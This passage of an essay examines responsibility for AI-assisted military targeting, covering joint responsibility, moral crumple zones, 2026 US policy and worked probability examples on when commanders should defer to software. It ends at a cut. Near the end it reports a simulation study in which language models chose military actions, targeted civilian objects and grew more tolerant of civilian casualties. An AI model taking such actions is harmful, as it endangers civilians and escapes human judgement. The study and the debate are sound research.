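Each person involved in a wrongful death can be fully to blame for it, however many others are involved. Suppose a missile launches only when two officers turn their keys, and both turn them knowing that the target is a hospital. Each is fully to blame. If the designers had required a third key and a third officer had turned it, the first two would have done the same thing with the same knowledge, so it would be strange to blame them less. Compensation, unlike blame, is a fixed amount to be divided. If the army and a contractor together owe the family a certain sum, whatever the army pays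 leaves less for the contractor to pay.

The number of people involved can still affect how much blame each deserves, because it affects what each can reasonably rely on. A commander who knows that a competent analyst has checked the buildings has less reason to check them again.

Extra people can also make mistakes more likely to get through. Suppose three people check a target in turn, and each independently catches nine errors in ten. Only one error in a thousand will get past all of them. If each takes less care because the other two are there, and catches only half the errors, one in eight will get past, compared with one in ten for a single careful checker. If all three consult the same outdated record, as staff may have done before the strike on Minab, three careful checks will catch few more errors than one. Someone who designs such a process should know this, and is to blame for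 its foreseeable weaknesses even if each checker is also to blame for being careless.

### Joint responsibility

Seumas Miller (2025) explains in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)* how several people can be responsible for one killing. On his account, people act jointly when each intentionally does a part, correctly believing that together they will achieve a shared end. Each has that end only because the others have it too. Each is then responsible for their own part and, jointly with the others, for the outcome. This responsibility belongs to the individuals, so the account does not depend on the group having a mind of its own.

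His main example is a drone strike. A soldier reports a man who seems to be burying a roadside bomb, and a drone sends back close-up video. Analysts correctly judge that the man is laying a bomb, the commander gives the order, and an operator fires. A simpler version has only an analyst and an operator. The operator would not fire without the analyst's confirmation, and the analyst would not send it without expecting the operator to act on it. They share the aim that the man should die if, and only if, they know he is laying a bomb. Both are therefore responsible for killing him, although only the operator fired.

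The condition "if, and only if, they know" matters most in the truck case. A staff that shares this end aims both to destroy rocket carriers and to avoid destroying anything else. An analyst who confirms the label without looking at the images has given up the second aim, as has a commander who ignores the note about the unchecked buildings. The gun crew may have kept to both aims. All of them took part in killing the driver, but Miller distinguishes being responsible for an outcome from being blameworthy for it, so joint responsibility does not mean equal blame. He also thinks commanders should usually face heavier punishment than their subordinates.

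An army may make the commander alone formally accountable for a strike, but on one view a superior's authority does not necessarily cancel a subordinate's moral responsibility. The operator still chooses whether to fire, and should not if the attack would be unlawful.

When software replaces the analyst, the commander loses a colleague who was also responsible for identifying the target correctly. The commander depends on the software's output, but the software shares no goal with the commander and would produce the same output whether or not anyone intended to fire. For this reason, Miller's own model of a weapon with a person in the loop keeps a human analyst. The software suggests a target, and the analyst has to verify it, for example by studying closer images of how the people there behave.

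The account fits the people in the headquarters better than the people who built the software. A labeller who earns a few cents an image may not know that the pictures are for a weapon, in which case they cannot share the aim of destroying anything. Developers probably know the purpose but have no view about this truck. Miller says that designers and manufacturers share in the joint responsibility if they knew that a weapon was unpredictable and harm resulted. Those designers and manufacturers may well be to blame, but ordinary negligence explains why more simply than joint action does.

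When many people each contribute a little to a very bad outcome, Miller would consider making the whole institution or unit criminally liable, possibly including members whose only fault was failing to stop or report the others. This addresses the problem of many hands, because no individual contribution has to be large enough to count as a crime. But it could also make people liable who had no realistic way of knowing what their colleagues were doing, unless investigators apply the knowledge condition to each person separately.

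### The moral crumple zone

In practice, blame often falls on one person. The anthropologist M. C. Elish compares that person to a car's crumple zone, the part that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest the machine takes the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A control panel light showed that the system had sent a signal to close a valve. The operators took it to mean that the valve was closed, but it had stuck open. Early accounts of the accident stressed the operators' mistakes more than the panel's design.

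In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Arizona. Federal investigators found that the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone, and that Uber's poor safety culture had contributed to the crash. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment.

Vasquez deserved some blame, since watching the road was her job. Operators in such cases can be at fault, but the concept shows that people can blame them more than their control warrants while those who designed the arrangement escape blame. These are two separate injustices, and treating the operator more leniently corrects only the first.

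Holland Michel explains that the same could happen to a soldier who approves a target, whether the soldier, the computer or both made the mistake. In some cases, probably nobody will take the blame. Rebecca Crootof told him that there is already little responsibility for accidents in war. Secrecy makes this worse, especially at senior levels. In 2018 the Pentagon exempted Project Maven from freedom of information requests, so outsiders cannot easily find out who made which decisions.

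### Whether the person who acts owns the decision

Jack Shanahan, the first director of Project Maven, told Holland Michel that somebody would ultimately have to answer, and that this was core to being a commander. On this view, if a computer picks out the wrong target and a soldier shoots anyway, the soldier is responsible. Carol Smith, who studies the design of AI systems at Carnegie Mellon University and helped write AI guidelines for a Pentagon unit, thinks responsibility should be spread among everyone involved. She says that neither the lowest-paid nor the highest-paid person should be saddled with it, and that introducing AI should not change this.

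Holland Michel imagines a soldier on a rooftop whose teammates are about to cross open ground. A computerised gunsight draws a red box around a figure in a window who seems to be preparing to shoot. The soldier can't see the figure clearly, but the sight has an excellent record, so the soldier fires, and the figure turns out to be a child.

Under Shanahan's view, the child's parents have somebody who cannot send them to another office, and a soldier who expects to answer for every shot has a strong reason to be careful. But this view leaves out the company that made the box red and any officer who issued the sight without explaining how it fails. Smith's view includes them, though "everyone is responsible" can end up meaning that nobody is, unless someone specifies what each person was supposed to do.

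The two views are largely compatible if blaming one party does not reduce the blame on another. The soldier can be fully responsible for the decision to fire, and the company fully responsible for choosing a colour that suggests danger. Smith also agrees with Shanahan that a person who overrules the machine makes the decision their own and will have to face the consequences.

Together, these opinions could leave the soldier blamed both for trusting the sight when it is wrong and for doubting it when it is right. In either case, blame would be fair only if the soldier ignored something they knew or should have known at the time.

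### Agreeing to take the blame

Some philosophers suggest that people can fill a responsibility gap by accepting responsibility they would not otherwise have. Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard propose a version of this in *Accepting Moral Responsibility for the Actions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022). The people who design and deploy an autonomous weapon cannot foresee everything it will do. They may go ahead anyway, hoping that nothing terrible happens but accepting in advance that they will be responsible if it does. Taddeo and Blanchard call this a moral gambit and think it is permissible for non-lethal autonomous weapons but not for lethal ones. An official who fields a decision-support system takes a similar gamble, because the model may have flaws that nobody has found.

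Trystan Goetze's *Mind the Gap* (2022) bases responsibility on a relationship rather than a prior agreement. Parents whose small child breaks a neighbour's window usually apologise and pay for it, even if they were supervising the child properly. They feel that the child's actions are partly their business in a way that they aren't a passer-by's. Goetze calls such ties "moral entanglement" and argues that computing professionals have them to the systems they build, so they should take responsibility for the harm those systems do, even when they are not to blame for it.

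Agreement can make some burdens fair. Someone who guarantees a friend's loan has to pay if the friend defaults. An official who signs for a targeting system could promise to explain its mistakes to the victims' families, or to resign if it kills more civilians than the tests predicted. But blame includes a judgement about what a person did, and agreeing to be blamed cannot make that judgement true. A man who falsely confesses to protect his brother has agreed to be blamed for a crime he didn't commit.

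An official's agreement to take the blame adds less than it seems to. If fielding the system was an unreasonable risk, the official is to blame with or without the agreement. If the risk was reasonable, the agreement creates duties to explain and to make amends, but it doesn't make the official guilty. Those duties are still worth having, because they give the victim's family somebody to go to and give the official a reason to read the test results before signing.

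Consent also has to be free and informed. A senior official can usually see the test results and decline to sign. A junior soldier assigned to the approval screen has probably seen no test results and would risk their career by refusing. If the army asked that soldier to sign a statement accepting responsibility for the system's errors, the statement would mainly protect the people who wrote it. Goetze's idea is similarly dangerous if it leads a company to expect programmers to take responsibility that belongs to its executives. The idea is most convincing when applied to the people who had the most power over the system and gained the most from it.

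### The truck, person by person

Each person's duties before a strike depend on what they can do about it, which is often more than the size of their contribution suggests.

The labellers owed little beyond honest work if nobody had told them what the images were for. Their employer had wider duties because it decided how long they could spend on each image, whether they had examples of tankers and launchers to compare, and whether they could mark a vehicle "unsure". If a labeller had to guess because the form had no "unsure" option, the employer should be held responsible for the guess.

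The developers owed the army tests on the kinds of vehicle found in the region, and error rates in a form that commanders could use. Suppose the model correctly classifies 97 per cent of rocket carriers and 97 per cent of other trucks. If 1,000 trucks enter the area and only 20 carry rockets, the model will correctly identify about 19 of them, but it will also mislabel about 29 of the other 980. About three in five of the trucks it labels as rocket carriers will therefore be carrying something else. A company that truthfully tells the army that its model is 97 per cent accurate, and nothing more, leaves out what the commander most needs to know. After the strike, the developers must be able to say what they tested, what they found and whom they told.

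American policy is also reducing what builders can do once a system is in use. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed in June, directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that the armed forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. The policy has an obvious military reason, but it means that a developer who learns after the sale that a model confuses tankers with launchers could warn the army and offer a correction, but not withdraw the model on its own authority. Testing before the sale therefore matters more, and the army is responsible for how it responds to a warning.

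The officials who bought the system had a duty to have it tested independently under local conditions, provide training for its users, and assign somebody to watch for errors afterwards. They also had to decide how far staff could act on a label alone. They are responsible for the judgement that the system was good enough for this use in this place.

The senior commander who set the pace of operations owed the staff time to check and had to make it safe to refuse, since permission to abort a strike means little if officers lose their posts for using it. Under the legal doctrine of command responsibility, commanders are criminally liable for subordinates' crimes that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. The doctrine fits the truck case poorly, because software cannot commit a crime and a subordinate's honest mistake isn't one. The broader moral idea behind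 it is that someone with the power to decide how others work is responsible for the foreseeable results, including strikes they never heard about at the time.

The analyst must give the commander a second source that did not come through the same software, or say that there isn't one. Legal advisers have a similar duty to say when they don't have time to answer properly. Afterwards, the analyst must explain what they looked at and how they described the remaining doubt. An analyst who wrote "probable" and saw a colleague change it to "confirmed" has met the duty to report doubt, provided they objected when they saw the change.

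The commander who approved the strike had a duty to ask about the unchecked buildings. Other duties came earlier, such as learning how the system fails or refusing to start a shift with no analyst on duty. The commander answers for the decision as a whole. Relying on the analyst may be a good reason for having approved the strike, but the commander cannot leave it to someone else to explain that.

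The gun crew probably saw only coordinates and an order. They could check that the order was genuine, aim accurately, and refuse to fire if their own map showed a hospital there. If they did all this, they took part in the driver's death but bear very little blame for it. A soldier using Fire Weaver sees the target through the weapon's own sights and could notice more than the gun crew, so that soldier has a greater duty to check the target.

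Several of these people may have failed at once. One person's failure excuses another only to the extent that it deprived them of knowledge or choice. If the developers concealed the error rate, the commander has an excuse for not allowing for it, but not for ignoring the note on the screen, which the commander could still read.

### What governments and armed forces say

Official statements in the United States mostly focus on the last person who could have said no. In spring 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee that "humans make decisions" and that AI "is not making lethal decisions", as Lyngaas reported. His statement is compatible with almost any way of working, whether a commander spends a day on each target or approves one every 45 seconds.

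Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 made a similar objection, saying that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). One of them, Anna Mysyshyn, told the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a House of Representatives body, that an approval button does not by itself demonstrate control. She is right, because a record of approvals proves only that somebody pressed the button. To demonstrate control, an army would also need to show what that person could see, how long they had, what other evidence they used, and what happened to people who refused.

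The Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), gives duties to builders and officials as well as to the person who fires. It requires rigorous checks of hardware and software, realistic testing, and training and doctrine suited to each system. A department summary adds that people who authorise, direct or operate such weapons must do so with "appropriate care". But the directive excludes systems that are not weapon systems, and it is unclear how far it covers a program that only recommends targets. The Pentagon did cite the directive when Lyngaas asked about its legal guidance on AI in war.

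The White House memorandum of June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline passed in September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version. Under the memorandum's accountability clause, commanders and agency heads remain responsible for ensuring that AI is not used for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance. The clause protects Americans' civil liberties and does not mention people killed in strikes. The targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April comes closer to addressing lethal decisions. According to NDTV, it says that relying exclusively on AI "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but does not supply them.

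The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 aims to make the department an "AI-first" fighting force. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The auditors surveyed ten officials, each working on a different military AI project. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations. Four said their projects' requirements did not align with the Pentagon's tenets for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use. The Pentagon has more than 300 such projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage, so the survey cannot show how common these problems are. Still, officials who do not know whether anyone will monitor a system for errors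 have a weak excuse if they later say they were unaware of those errors.

The office meant to help such officials had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). A council on responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and the auditors found that it still had no charter setting out its duties. Representative Don Bacon, a Republican from Nebraska, said at a May 2025 hearing that the department often has "too little clarity in who is responsible for what".

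Congress may write some of these duties into law. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes a defence bill that would forbid using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", though it does not explain what that judgement involves. The bill would also require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons, which could help outsiders learn who did what. Democrats blocked the Senate version in July to protest against the war with Iran, and War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight* reported in the autumn that it had not advanced since.

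Allied standards are equally general. The Cove, a professional development site of the Australian Army, compares the American phrase with Britain's "appropriate human oversight" and with a NATO principle that "clear human responsibility shall apply". In the United Nations talks, states agreed in 2019 on non-binding principles, including that people must keep responsibility because accountability cannot pass to machines. The description of autonomous weapons that experts adopted in September 2026 covers attacks that no operator approves, so it offers little guidance on the responsibility of a commander who presses "Approve" or of the people who decided what that commander would see. Under all these standards, somebody must be responsible, but each state largely decides who is responsible for what.

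### Building the duty into the software

A company can make some of these duties hard to skip. Courtney Bowman, who directs privacy and civil liberties engineering at Palantir, told Holland Michel that the company builds "engineered inefficiencies" into the points in a decision where users should slow down. If the software reports an enemy troop movement, for example, it might require the user to find a second source of intelligence before acting. Holland Michel noticed that the program in Palantir's demonstration video did not appear to do this.

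It is a good idea for targeting software to pause until it has a second source, because a junior operator can find it very difficult to tell a superior that a strike must wait. With the pause built in, the operator does not have to defy anyone. The pause also makes responsibility easier to trace, because somebody has to decide whether to include it and who may switch it off, and a program can record both decisions and who made them.

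However, users soon learn to click through a second confirmation as quickly as the first, so a pause does not guarantee that they think about the decision. The requirement has to make them check evidence that could show the recommendation is wrong.

Pentagon programmers remain fully accountable for code they produce with AI, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Under a rule that took effect in September 2026, they must treat AI-written code as "unverified input", review it as rigorously as code written by hand, and record which models and significant datasets they used. The case for applying the same requirements to AI-generated targets is at least as strong.

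Armies may not want such delays. The US Army has said that in live tests it cut its targeting cycle from 20 minutes to 20 seconds. An article in War on the Rocks argues that Western armies cannot maintain their present form of oversight at such speeds. It calls on allied governments to agree now on which judgements must stay with people, and to use the same technology to improve oversight.

Delay is also impractical in some situations. DARPA first imagined its ambush-detection system as a device on a soldier's wrist. Its advisers objected that nobody could carry out the necessary checks while under fire, and the developers instead gave the system to a dedicated operator well behind the fighting. The rooftop soldier has no such operator. If the figure in the window is a sniper, a teammate may die in the time it takes to find a second source, and whoever required the pause will be accountable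 for that death too.

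## When a decision-maker ought to defer to a more accurate system

Requiring a commander to pause, find a second source or explain a strike assumes that the commander's judgement improves the decision, which may not be true. If a system can tell rocket carriers from water tankers more reliably than the commander can, overruling it will usually be a mistake, and some of those mistakes will kill people. There is a serious argument that such a commander is obliged to defer, meaning to accept the system's output in place of their own judgement rather than treat it as one piece of evidence.

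### The argument from accuracy

The argument needs only a few steps:

1. A commander ought to avoid killing civilians and ought to stop enemy fighters from killing others.
2. For a certain kind of target, a system is right more often than the commander, and the commander knows this.
3. So when their answers differ, the system's answer is more likely to be the right one.
4. Over many strikes, a commander who overrules the system will therefore make more mistakes than one who defers.
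5. It is wrong to make more lethal mistakes than necessary for the sake of deciding for oneself.

The third step holds even if the system and the commander tend to make the same mistakes. When a question has only two possible answers, the source that is right more often overall must also be right in most disagreements.

The fifth step is persuasive because other people bear the risks of the commander's independence. In *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, Thomas Simpson, who with Vincent Müller defended the use of autonomous weapons that reduce the risk to civilians, compares commanders with patients. He argues that a patient may reject an AI's diagnosis because nobody can explain it, and accept a worse chance of recovery, since the risk is the patient's own. Commanders take risks with the lives of soldiers and civilians, so in his view they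 may not give up a better result for the sake of an explanation. Simpson thinks commanders "have a duty to comply" with an AI's recommendation if the army knows that it would serve the campaign better and reduce those risks.

### When another's judgement may replace one's own

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed an influential account of when people should let someone else decide for them. Raz, in *The Problem of Authority* (2006), asks what could justify "subjecting one's will to that of another". His answer, the service conception, is that an authority is legitimate when it helps people do what they already have reason to do. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, sets out three conditions:

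- Normal justification: people do better at acting on the reasons they already have if they follow the authority than if they do not.
- Independence: on this matter, acting on the right reasons is more important than deciding for oneself.
- Dependence: the authority bases its directives on the reasons that already apply to the people it directs.

When these conditions hold, an order gives people a reason to follow it and a reason not to act on the considerations against it.

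Raz was writing about agents who issue commands, which targeting software does not do. But he compares obeying an authority with taking advice and using technical devices, and his conditions are a useful test for all three. His normal justification condition restates the accuracy argument. His dependence condition would rule out deferring to a system designed to destroy as many targets a day as possible, because the commander's reasons include the lives of people nearby, which the designers left out of the system's goal.

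The independence condition gives a commander only limited support for refusing to defer. Raz mainly has in mind the value of shaping one's own life, which is a reason to choose one's own career or spouse even if somebody else would choose better. A commander who decides whether a truck driver lives or dies is deciding about someone else's life. Anyone who thinks, as Schwarz does, that a decision to kill has no solution a computer could find will already have rejected the comparison between commander and system.

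Robert Wolff, a philosophical anarchist, held that authority is incompatible with moral autonomy. *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism* (Gur, 2024) compares his view with Raz's. Raz replies that people who follow an authority still rely on themselves, because they use their own judgement in deciding to recognise it. Kirby points out that this reply works only if people have good grounds for believing that the authority meets Raz's conditions. Raz requires such grounds in some places and seems not to require them in others.

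It seems right to require that commanders have good reason to think a targeting system is accurate before they defer to it. A commander who trusts a program only because it was already available has not judged its accuracy, even if the program happens to be excellent. But this requirement is hard to meet in war. Simpson notes that a system's record comes from exercises, which don't involve the real enemy, and that the enemy changes its methods once fighting begins.

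### Replacing a judgement or adding to it

Even a commander with good grounds for trusting a system might treat its output as strong evidence instead of deferring to it. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) uses the term "AI preemptionism" for the view that the output should replace the user's own reasons. The main argument for this view, which Raz also used, is that if a source has a reliably better track record than you, mixing your own opinion with its answer can only make you wrong more often.

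Lange rejects this view, partly because even a very reliable system can leave out something its user knows, and its success encourages the user to assume that it has taken everything into account. He argues that users should treat the output as one weighty reason among others. They should defer to it unless the question falls outside the area in which the system has proved reliable, there are signs of bias or repeated errors, a comparably reliable source disagrees, or they have evidence that the system probably did not take into account.

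A calculation can show when the choice between replacing and adding matters. Suppose an analyst and a system each classify men as combatants or civilians, on these assumptions:

- Before anyone looks, a man is as likely to be a combatant as a civilian.
- The analyst is right 70 per cent of the time and the system 85 per cent.
- Each is as likely to mistake a combatant for a civilian as the reverse.
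- Their errors are independent, so a mistake by the system about one man does not make the analyst more likely to be mistaken about him.

If the system and the analyst both answer "combatant", the odds that the man is a combatant are (0.85 ÷ 0.15) × (0.70 ÷ 0.30), or about 13 to 1, a probability of about 93 per cent. If the system answers "combatant" and the analyst answers "civilian", the odds are (0.85 ÷ 0.15) × (0.30 ÷ 0.70), or about 2.4 to 1, a probability of about 71 per cent.

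Whether a 71 per cent probability that the man is a combatant is high enough to strike depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Call this probability *p*, and suppose that wrongly killing a civilian is *k* times as bad as missing a combatant. The expected harm is *p* from holding fire and *k*(1 − *p*) from striking, so striking is better only if *p* is greater than *k*/(*k* + 1). If *k* = 2, the threshold is 67 per cent, and the commander should follow the system despite the analyst's doubts. If *k* = 3, the threshold is 75 per cent, and the commander should heed the analyst's dissent and hold fire.

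The table applies three rules to 2,000 men, half of them combatants. Each rule's penalty is the number of combatants missed plus *k* times the number of civilians killed.

| Rule | Combatants struck | Combatants missed | Civilians killed | Cost if *k* = 2 | Cost if *k* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the analyst | 700 | 300 | 300 | 900 | 1,200 |
| Follow the system | 850 | 150 | 150 | 450 | 600 |
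| Strike only if both agree | 595 | 405 | 45 | 495 | 540 |

Following the system instead of the analyst halves the number of civilians killed, so the accuracy argument holds for the choice between them. Requiring both to agree saves another 105 civilians but misses another 255 combatants, about 2.4 for each civilian saved. Anyone who thinks killing a civilian is more than about 2.4 times as bad as missing a combatant should prefer that rule.

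The track-record argument leaves this out because it is based only on how often an answer is right, which treats the two kinds of mistake as equally bad. If they were equally bad, the analyst's opinion would never change the decision. Lange's exceptions are also too narrow. An analyst who is right 70 per cent of the time is not comparably reliable and may have no new evidence, yet with *k* = 3 the analyst's dissent is reason enough to hold fire. The arithmetic omits the option of waiting for better information, which will often be better than either striking or letting the man go.

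### What agreement is worth

The figure of 93 per cent depends on the analyst forming an independent view. If the analyst approves whatever appears on the screen, the probability stays at 85 per cent. An army that believes it has two checks will expect 7 civilians among every 100 people it strikes, when the real number is 15. The same miscalculation can happen with a conscientious analyst who sees only the image that the software misclassified. If a tarpaulin makes a water tanker look like a launcher, the analyst and the software will probably both misidentify it.

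An analyst's view is still useful evidence when it is only partly independent of the system. Suppose the analyst copies the system half the time, at random, and forms an independent view the other half. Agreement then raises the probability from 85 to only 88 per cent. But an objection still lowers it to 71 per cent, as before, because the analyst can object only after forming an independent view. Given how readily people gave way to advice in some of the experiments, a commander has reason to discount a colleague's agreement with the software but to take an objection seriously.

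### When real targets are rare

As with the 1,000 trucks, false alarms can outnumber correct identifications when few of the people an army watches are combatants. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 men in a district are fighters, and a system detects 90 per cent of fighters and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else. It will flag 45 fighters and about 48 other men. The system classifies roughly 95 per cent of the men correctly, about the same share as a rule that treats every man as a civilian.

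A flagged man in this district has about a 49 per cent chance of being a fighter, so the flag alone would not justify a strike even if the commander thought killing an innocent man was no worse than missing a fighter. If the analyst from the earlier example independently agrees, the probability rises to 69 per cent. That is enough to justify a strike if killing an innocent man is twice as bad as missing a fighter (*k* = 2), but not if it is three times as bad (*k* = 3).

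The system is still much better than the analyst, who without its help would be right only about 11 per cent of the time when identifying a man here as a fighter. Comparing their accuracy can show whose answer a commander should prefer, but not whether either answer is reliable enough to justify killing someone. A commander who decides to strike just because the system is better at identifying fighters has not considered whether it is good enough.

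### Unpredictable brilliance

Simpson's strongest examples are recommendations that no human expert would have made. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by the AI company DeepMind, played the board game Go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Move 37 of the second game shocked the commentators. Fan Hui, a professional player judging the match, said that people never play such a move because "it's just bad". AlphaGo estimated the chance that a human would have chosen it at one in 10,000. Later commentators treated it as the move that won the game.

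Simpson calls this quality "unpredictable brilliance". He attributes it partly to practice, since a later version of AlphaGo played 4.9 million games against itself, and partly to the goal its designers set. AlphaGo maximised its chance of winning and ignored the margin, whereas people like to win by a lot. Similarly, an AI that beat human pilots 5–0 in simulated dogfights favoured head-on gun attacks, which are so dangerous that pilots are not allowed to practise them.

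A system at a headquarters might recommend sending a tank into a town, where officers would normally send infantry because tanks are vulnerable in narrow streets. The system may have evidence that few enemy infantry are there, but the commander may be unable to see that evidence. Simpson thinks the commander can then rely only on the system's general reliability, since the recommendation conflicts with the principles she would normally use to assess it. Once she has confirmed that the system suits the situation, she can do little but accept its advice. Responsibility shifts to the institutions that tested and authorised the system, and if she has followed their guidance, she deserves neither blame for a failure nor praise for a victory.

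But a commander should judge a surprising recommendation by how often the system is right when it surprises experts, not by its overall accuracy. In the earlier example, the system is right 85 per cent of the time overall, but only 71 per cent of the time when the analyst disagrees. An expert's surprise is evidence against the recommendation, so a commander who relies on the overall record will trust surprising recommendations too much. Armies could partly correct this by recording separately how such recommendations turned out in exercises. In war, the record will be much less informative than AlphaGo's, because every game of Go ends with a score, while a commander who follows one plan never finds out how the other would have gone, as Simpson himself observes.

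Go also has a single aim, whereas a commander has to achieve an objective, keep soldiers alive and spare civilians. A plan can serve one of these aims very well and another very badly. Simpson notes that a surprising plan almost always makes some soldiers safer by putting others in more danger, possibly without their knowing it. The duty to comply he describes applies to a recommendation that is better overall, but nobody can judge that without deciding how much each life and aim should count.

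### Deferring on facts and deferring on values

The second step of the accuracy argument, that the system is right more often than the commander, has little support when the question is one of value. Testers can measure a system's accuracy on a factual question, such as whether a truck is carrying rockets, by comparing its labels with what the trucks actually carried. They have no comparable way to check its answers on whether destroying the truck would justify the likely deaths of two neighbours. They could measure how often its output matches the verdicts of experienced officers and lawyers, but those people may themselves be wrong.

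Philosophers disagree about whether deferring on moral questions is a mistake even when the answer is right. Sarah McGrath named the problem in *The puzzle of pure moral deference* (2009), where pure moral deference means adopting someone's moral verdict when they know no more of the facts than you do. This seems odd, although trusting a stranger's directions does not, and the difference is puzzling if moral questions have right answers as questions about streets do. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* explains the oddity by likening moral deference to deferring to someone no better placed to judge than you are.

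In *Moral Testimony*, Hills (2013) thinks that a person who defers lacks moral understanding, the ability to grasp why something is right or wrong. Someone with this ability can explain the reasons in their own words and work out what to do in a similar case. A shopkeeper who gives the right change only because somebody told him to does the right thing, but not for the reasons that make it right, so Hills would say that his act lacks moral worth. Suppose the screen shows the expected deaths of the two neighbours in green, meaning "acceptable", and the commander approves the strike for that reason alone. On Hills's view, the commander's act would also lack moral worth, even if the deaths really were acceptable.

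Hills discusses several objections. Julia Markovits argues that a patient who takes a medicine because a doctor recommends it acts for a good reason, and that the same can be true of someone who follows moral advice. Paulina Sliwa thinks that deference looks bad mainly when the question is controversial or the person asking wants to avoid responsibility. Karen Jones describes Peter, who opposes sexism but is bad at recognising it and should have accepted what the women around him said. A commander who has just lost three soldiers may similarly have reason to distrust their own view of how many civilian deaths are acceptable, and to accept a calmer colleague's.

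David Enoch goes further in *Moral Deference*, arguing that people must minimise their risk of doing wrong, so they are sometimes morally required to defer to a moral expert. Other writers accept much of this but think deference still has drawbacks. *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, by Robert Howell, allows that deferring might almost always be the right choice, yet still be worse than coming to know the answer oneself. Knutzen, in *Deference and Ideals of Practical Agency*, agrees that refusing to defer can be reckless, but thinks some unease is reasonable even when one ought to defer. He also argues that continuing to hold a moral belief on someone else's word is generally worse than first adopting it that way. Following a colleague's verdict in an emergency is therefore easier to defend than approving strikes for years under a casualty limit that nobody in the headquarters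 can justify.

Moral worth is not the most important consideration in a strike. The people living near the truck would surely prefer a right decision from a commander who did not understand it to a wrong one from a commander who had thought deeply about it. Hills's account is more useful for the abilities it describes. A commander who does not know why two deaths were acceptable will not see that they stopped being acceptable once the launcher was reported empty. That commander also could not give the neighbours' families the explanation that answerability requires.

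Software also reflects somebody's values, even when it seems to report only facts. A developer who sets a program to recommend a strike at 80 per cent confidence has in effect set *k* at 4, assuming the confidence figures are accurate. If the developer chose 80 per cent because it gave a manageable number of alerts, the program still applies a weight to civilian lives, but nobody decided what that weight should be. A commander who defers to the program on values is deferring to that developer, whom the commander has probably never met.

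Choosing a different model can also change the values behind a decision. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated crises in which general-purpose language models chose military actions. All three models targeted civilian objects, but LLaMA-3.1 did so an average of 3.47 times per simulation and Gemini-2.5 0.90 times. The models' average tolerance for civilian casualties also rose as the crises went on, from 16.5 to 27.7 on the study's own scale. Companies have since replaced these models, and no army had adapted them for its own use, so the figures are weak evidence about current military systems, but they support Drinkall's point that choosing a model means choosing how much legal and moral risk to accept.

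Some deference on values is proper. Soldiers already follow rules of engagement that they did not write, and obedience is not the only reason they should. If each commander chose their own value for *k*, a family's survival could depend on who was on shift. A government that sets the value openly can apply it consistently and answer to the public for it.

### When deferring is a responsible choice

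A commander who defers still makes a decision, and can make it carefully by settling before an operation which outputs the staff will accept and when. That decision is responsible if:

- the question is factual, and testers have checked the system's answers against the truth in conditions like the present ones;
- the commander knows how often a positive identification is right in this area, where real targets may be rare, and how often it has been right when people disagreed with it;
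- that figure clears a threshold set by an identifiable official who can defend it;
- somebody has looked for evidence that the system did not have, such as a neighbour's account of water deliveries;
- the staff still practise identifying targets without the system, so that they can recognise when it is failing.

Lange himself expects few current AI systems to meet his conditions easily, though he thinks some narrow medical-imaging tools come close. A targeting system might meet them for one type of launcher in one kind of terrain and fail them a few miles away. Where it does meet them, a commander who overrules it has to justify doing so, and a hunch would be a poor justification if people died as a result.

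The case for deferring is strongest when the system's output is a reason not to fire. In the worked example, if the system classifies a man as a civilian and the analyst classifies him as a combatant, the chance that he is a combatant is only 29 per cent. A strike would make sense only if sparing a combatant were more than twice as bad as killing a civilian. That could be true if he might be about to kill many people. The crew of the Vincennes feared such an attack when they mistook an airliner for a descending fighter, although their ship's system had correctly recorded that it was climbing. Without such a danger, a commander who trusts the system enough to fire when it identifies a combatant has even better reason to hold fire when it identifies a civilian.

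## The argument that decision-makers must tolerate irresolvable discomfort

Elke Schwarz thinks that anyone who decides to kill must keep facing a moral problem that has no solution, and must tolerate the discomfort this causes. This holds even when a commander has good grounds for deferring to a system on a question of fact. Suppose the screen shows a rocket launcher, the system has nearly always been right about launchers in this terrain, and the estimate of two civilian deaths falls below the limit in the rules of engagement. The commander may be tempted to treat the whole decision as settled, but on Schwarz's view the moral problem remains.

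### How Schwarz's claim developed

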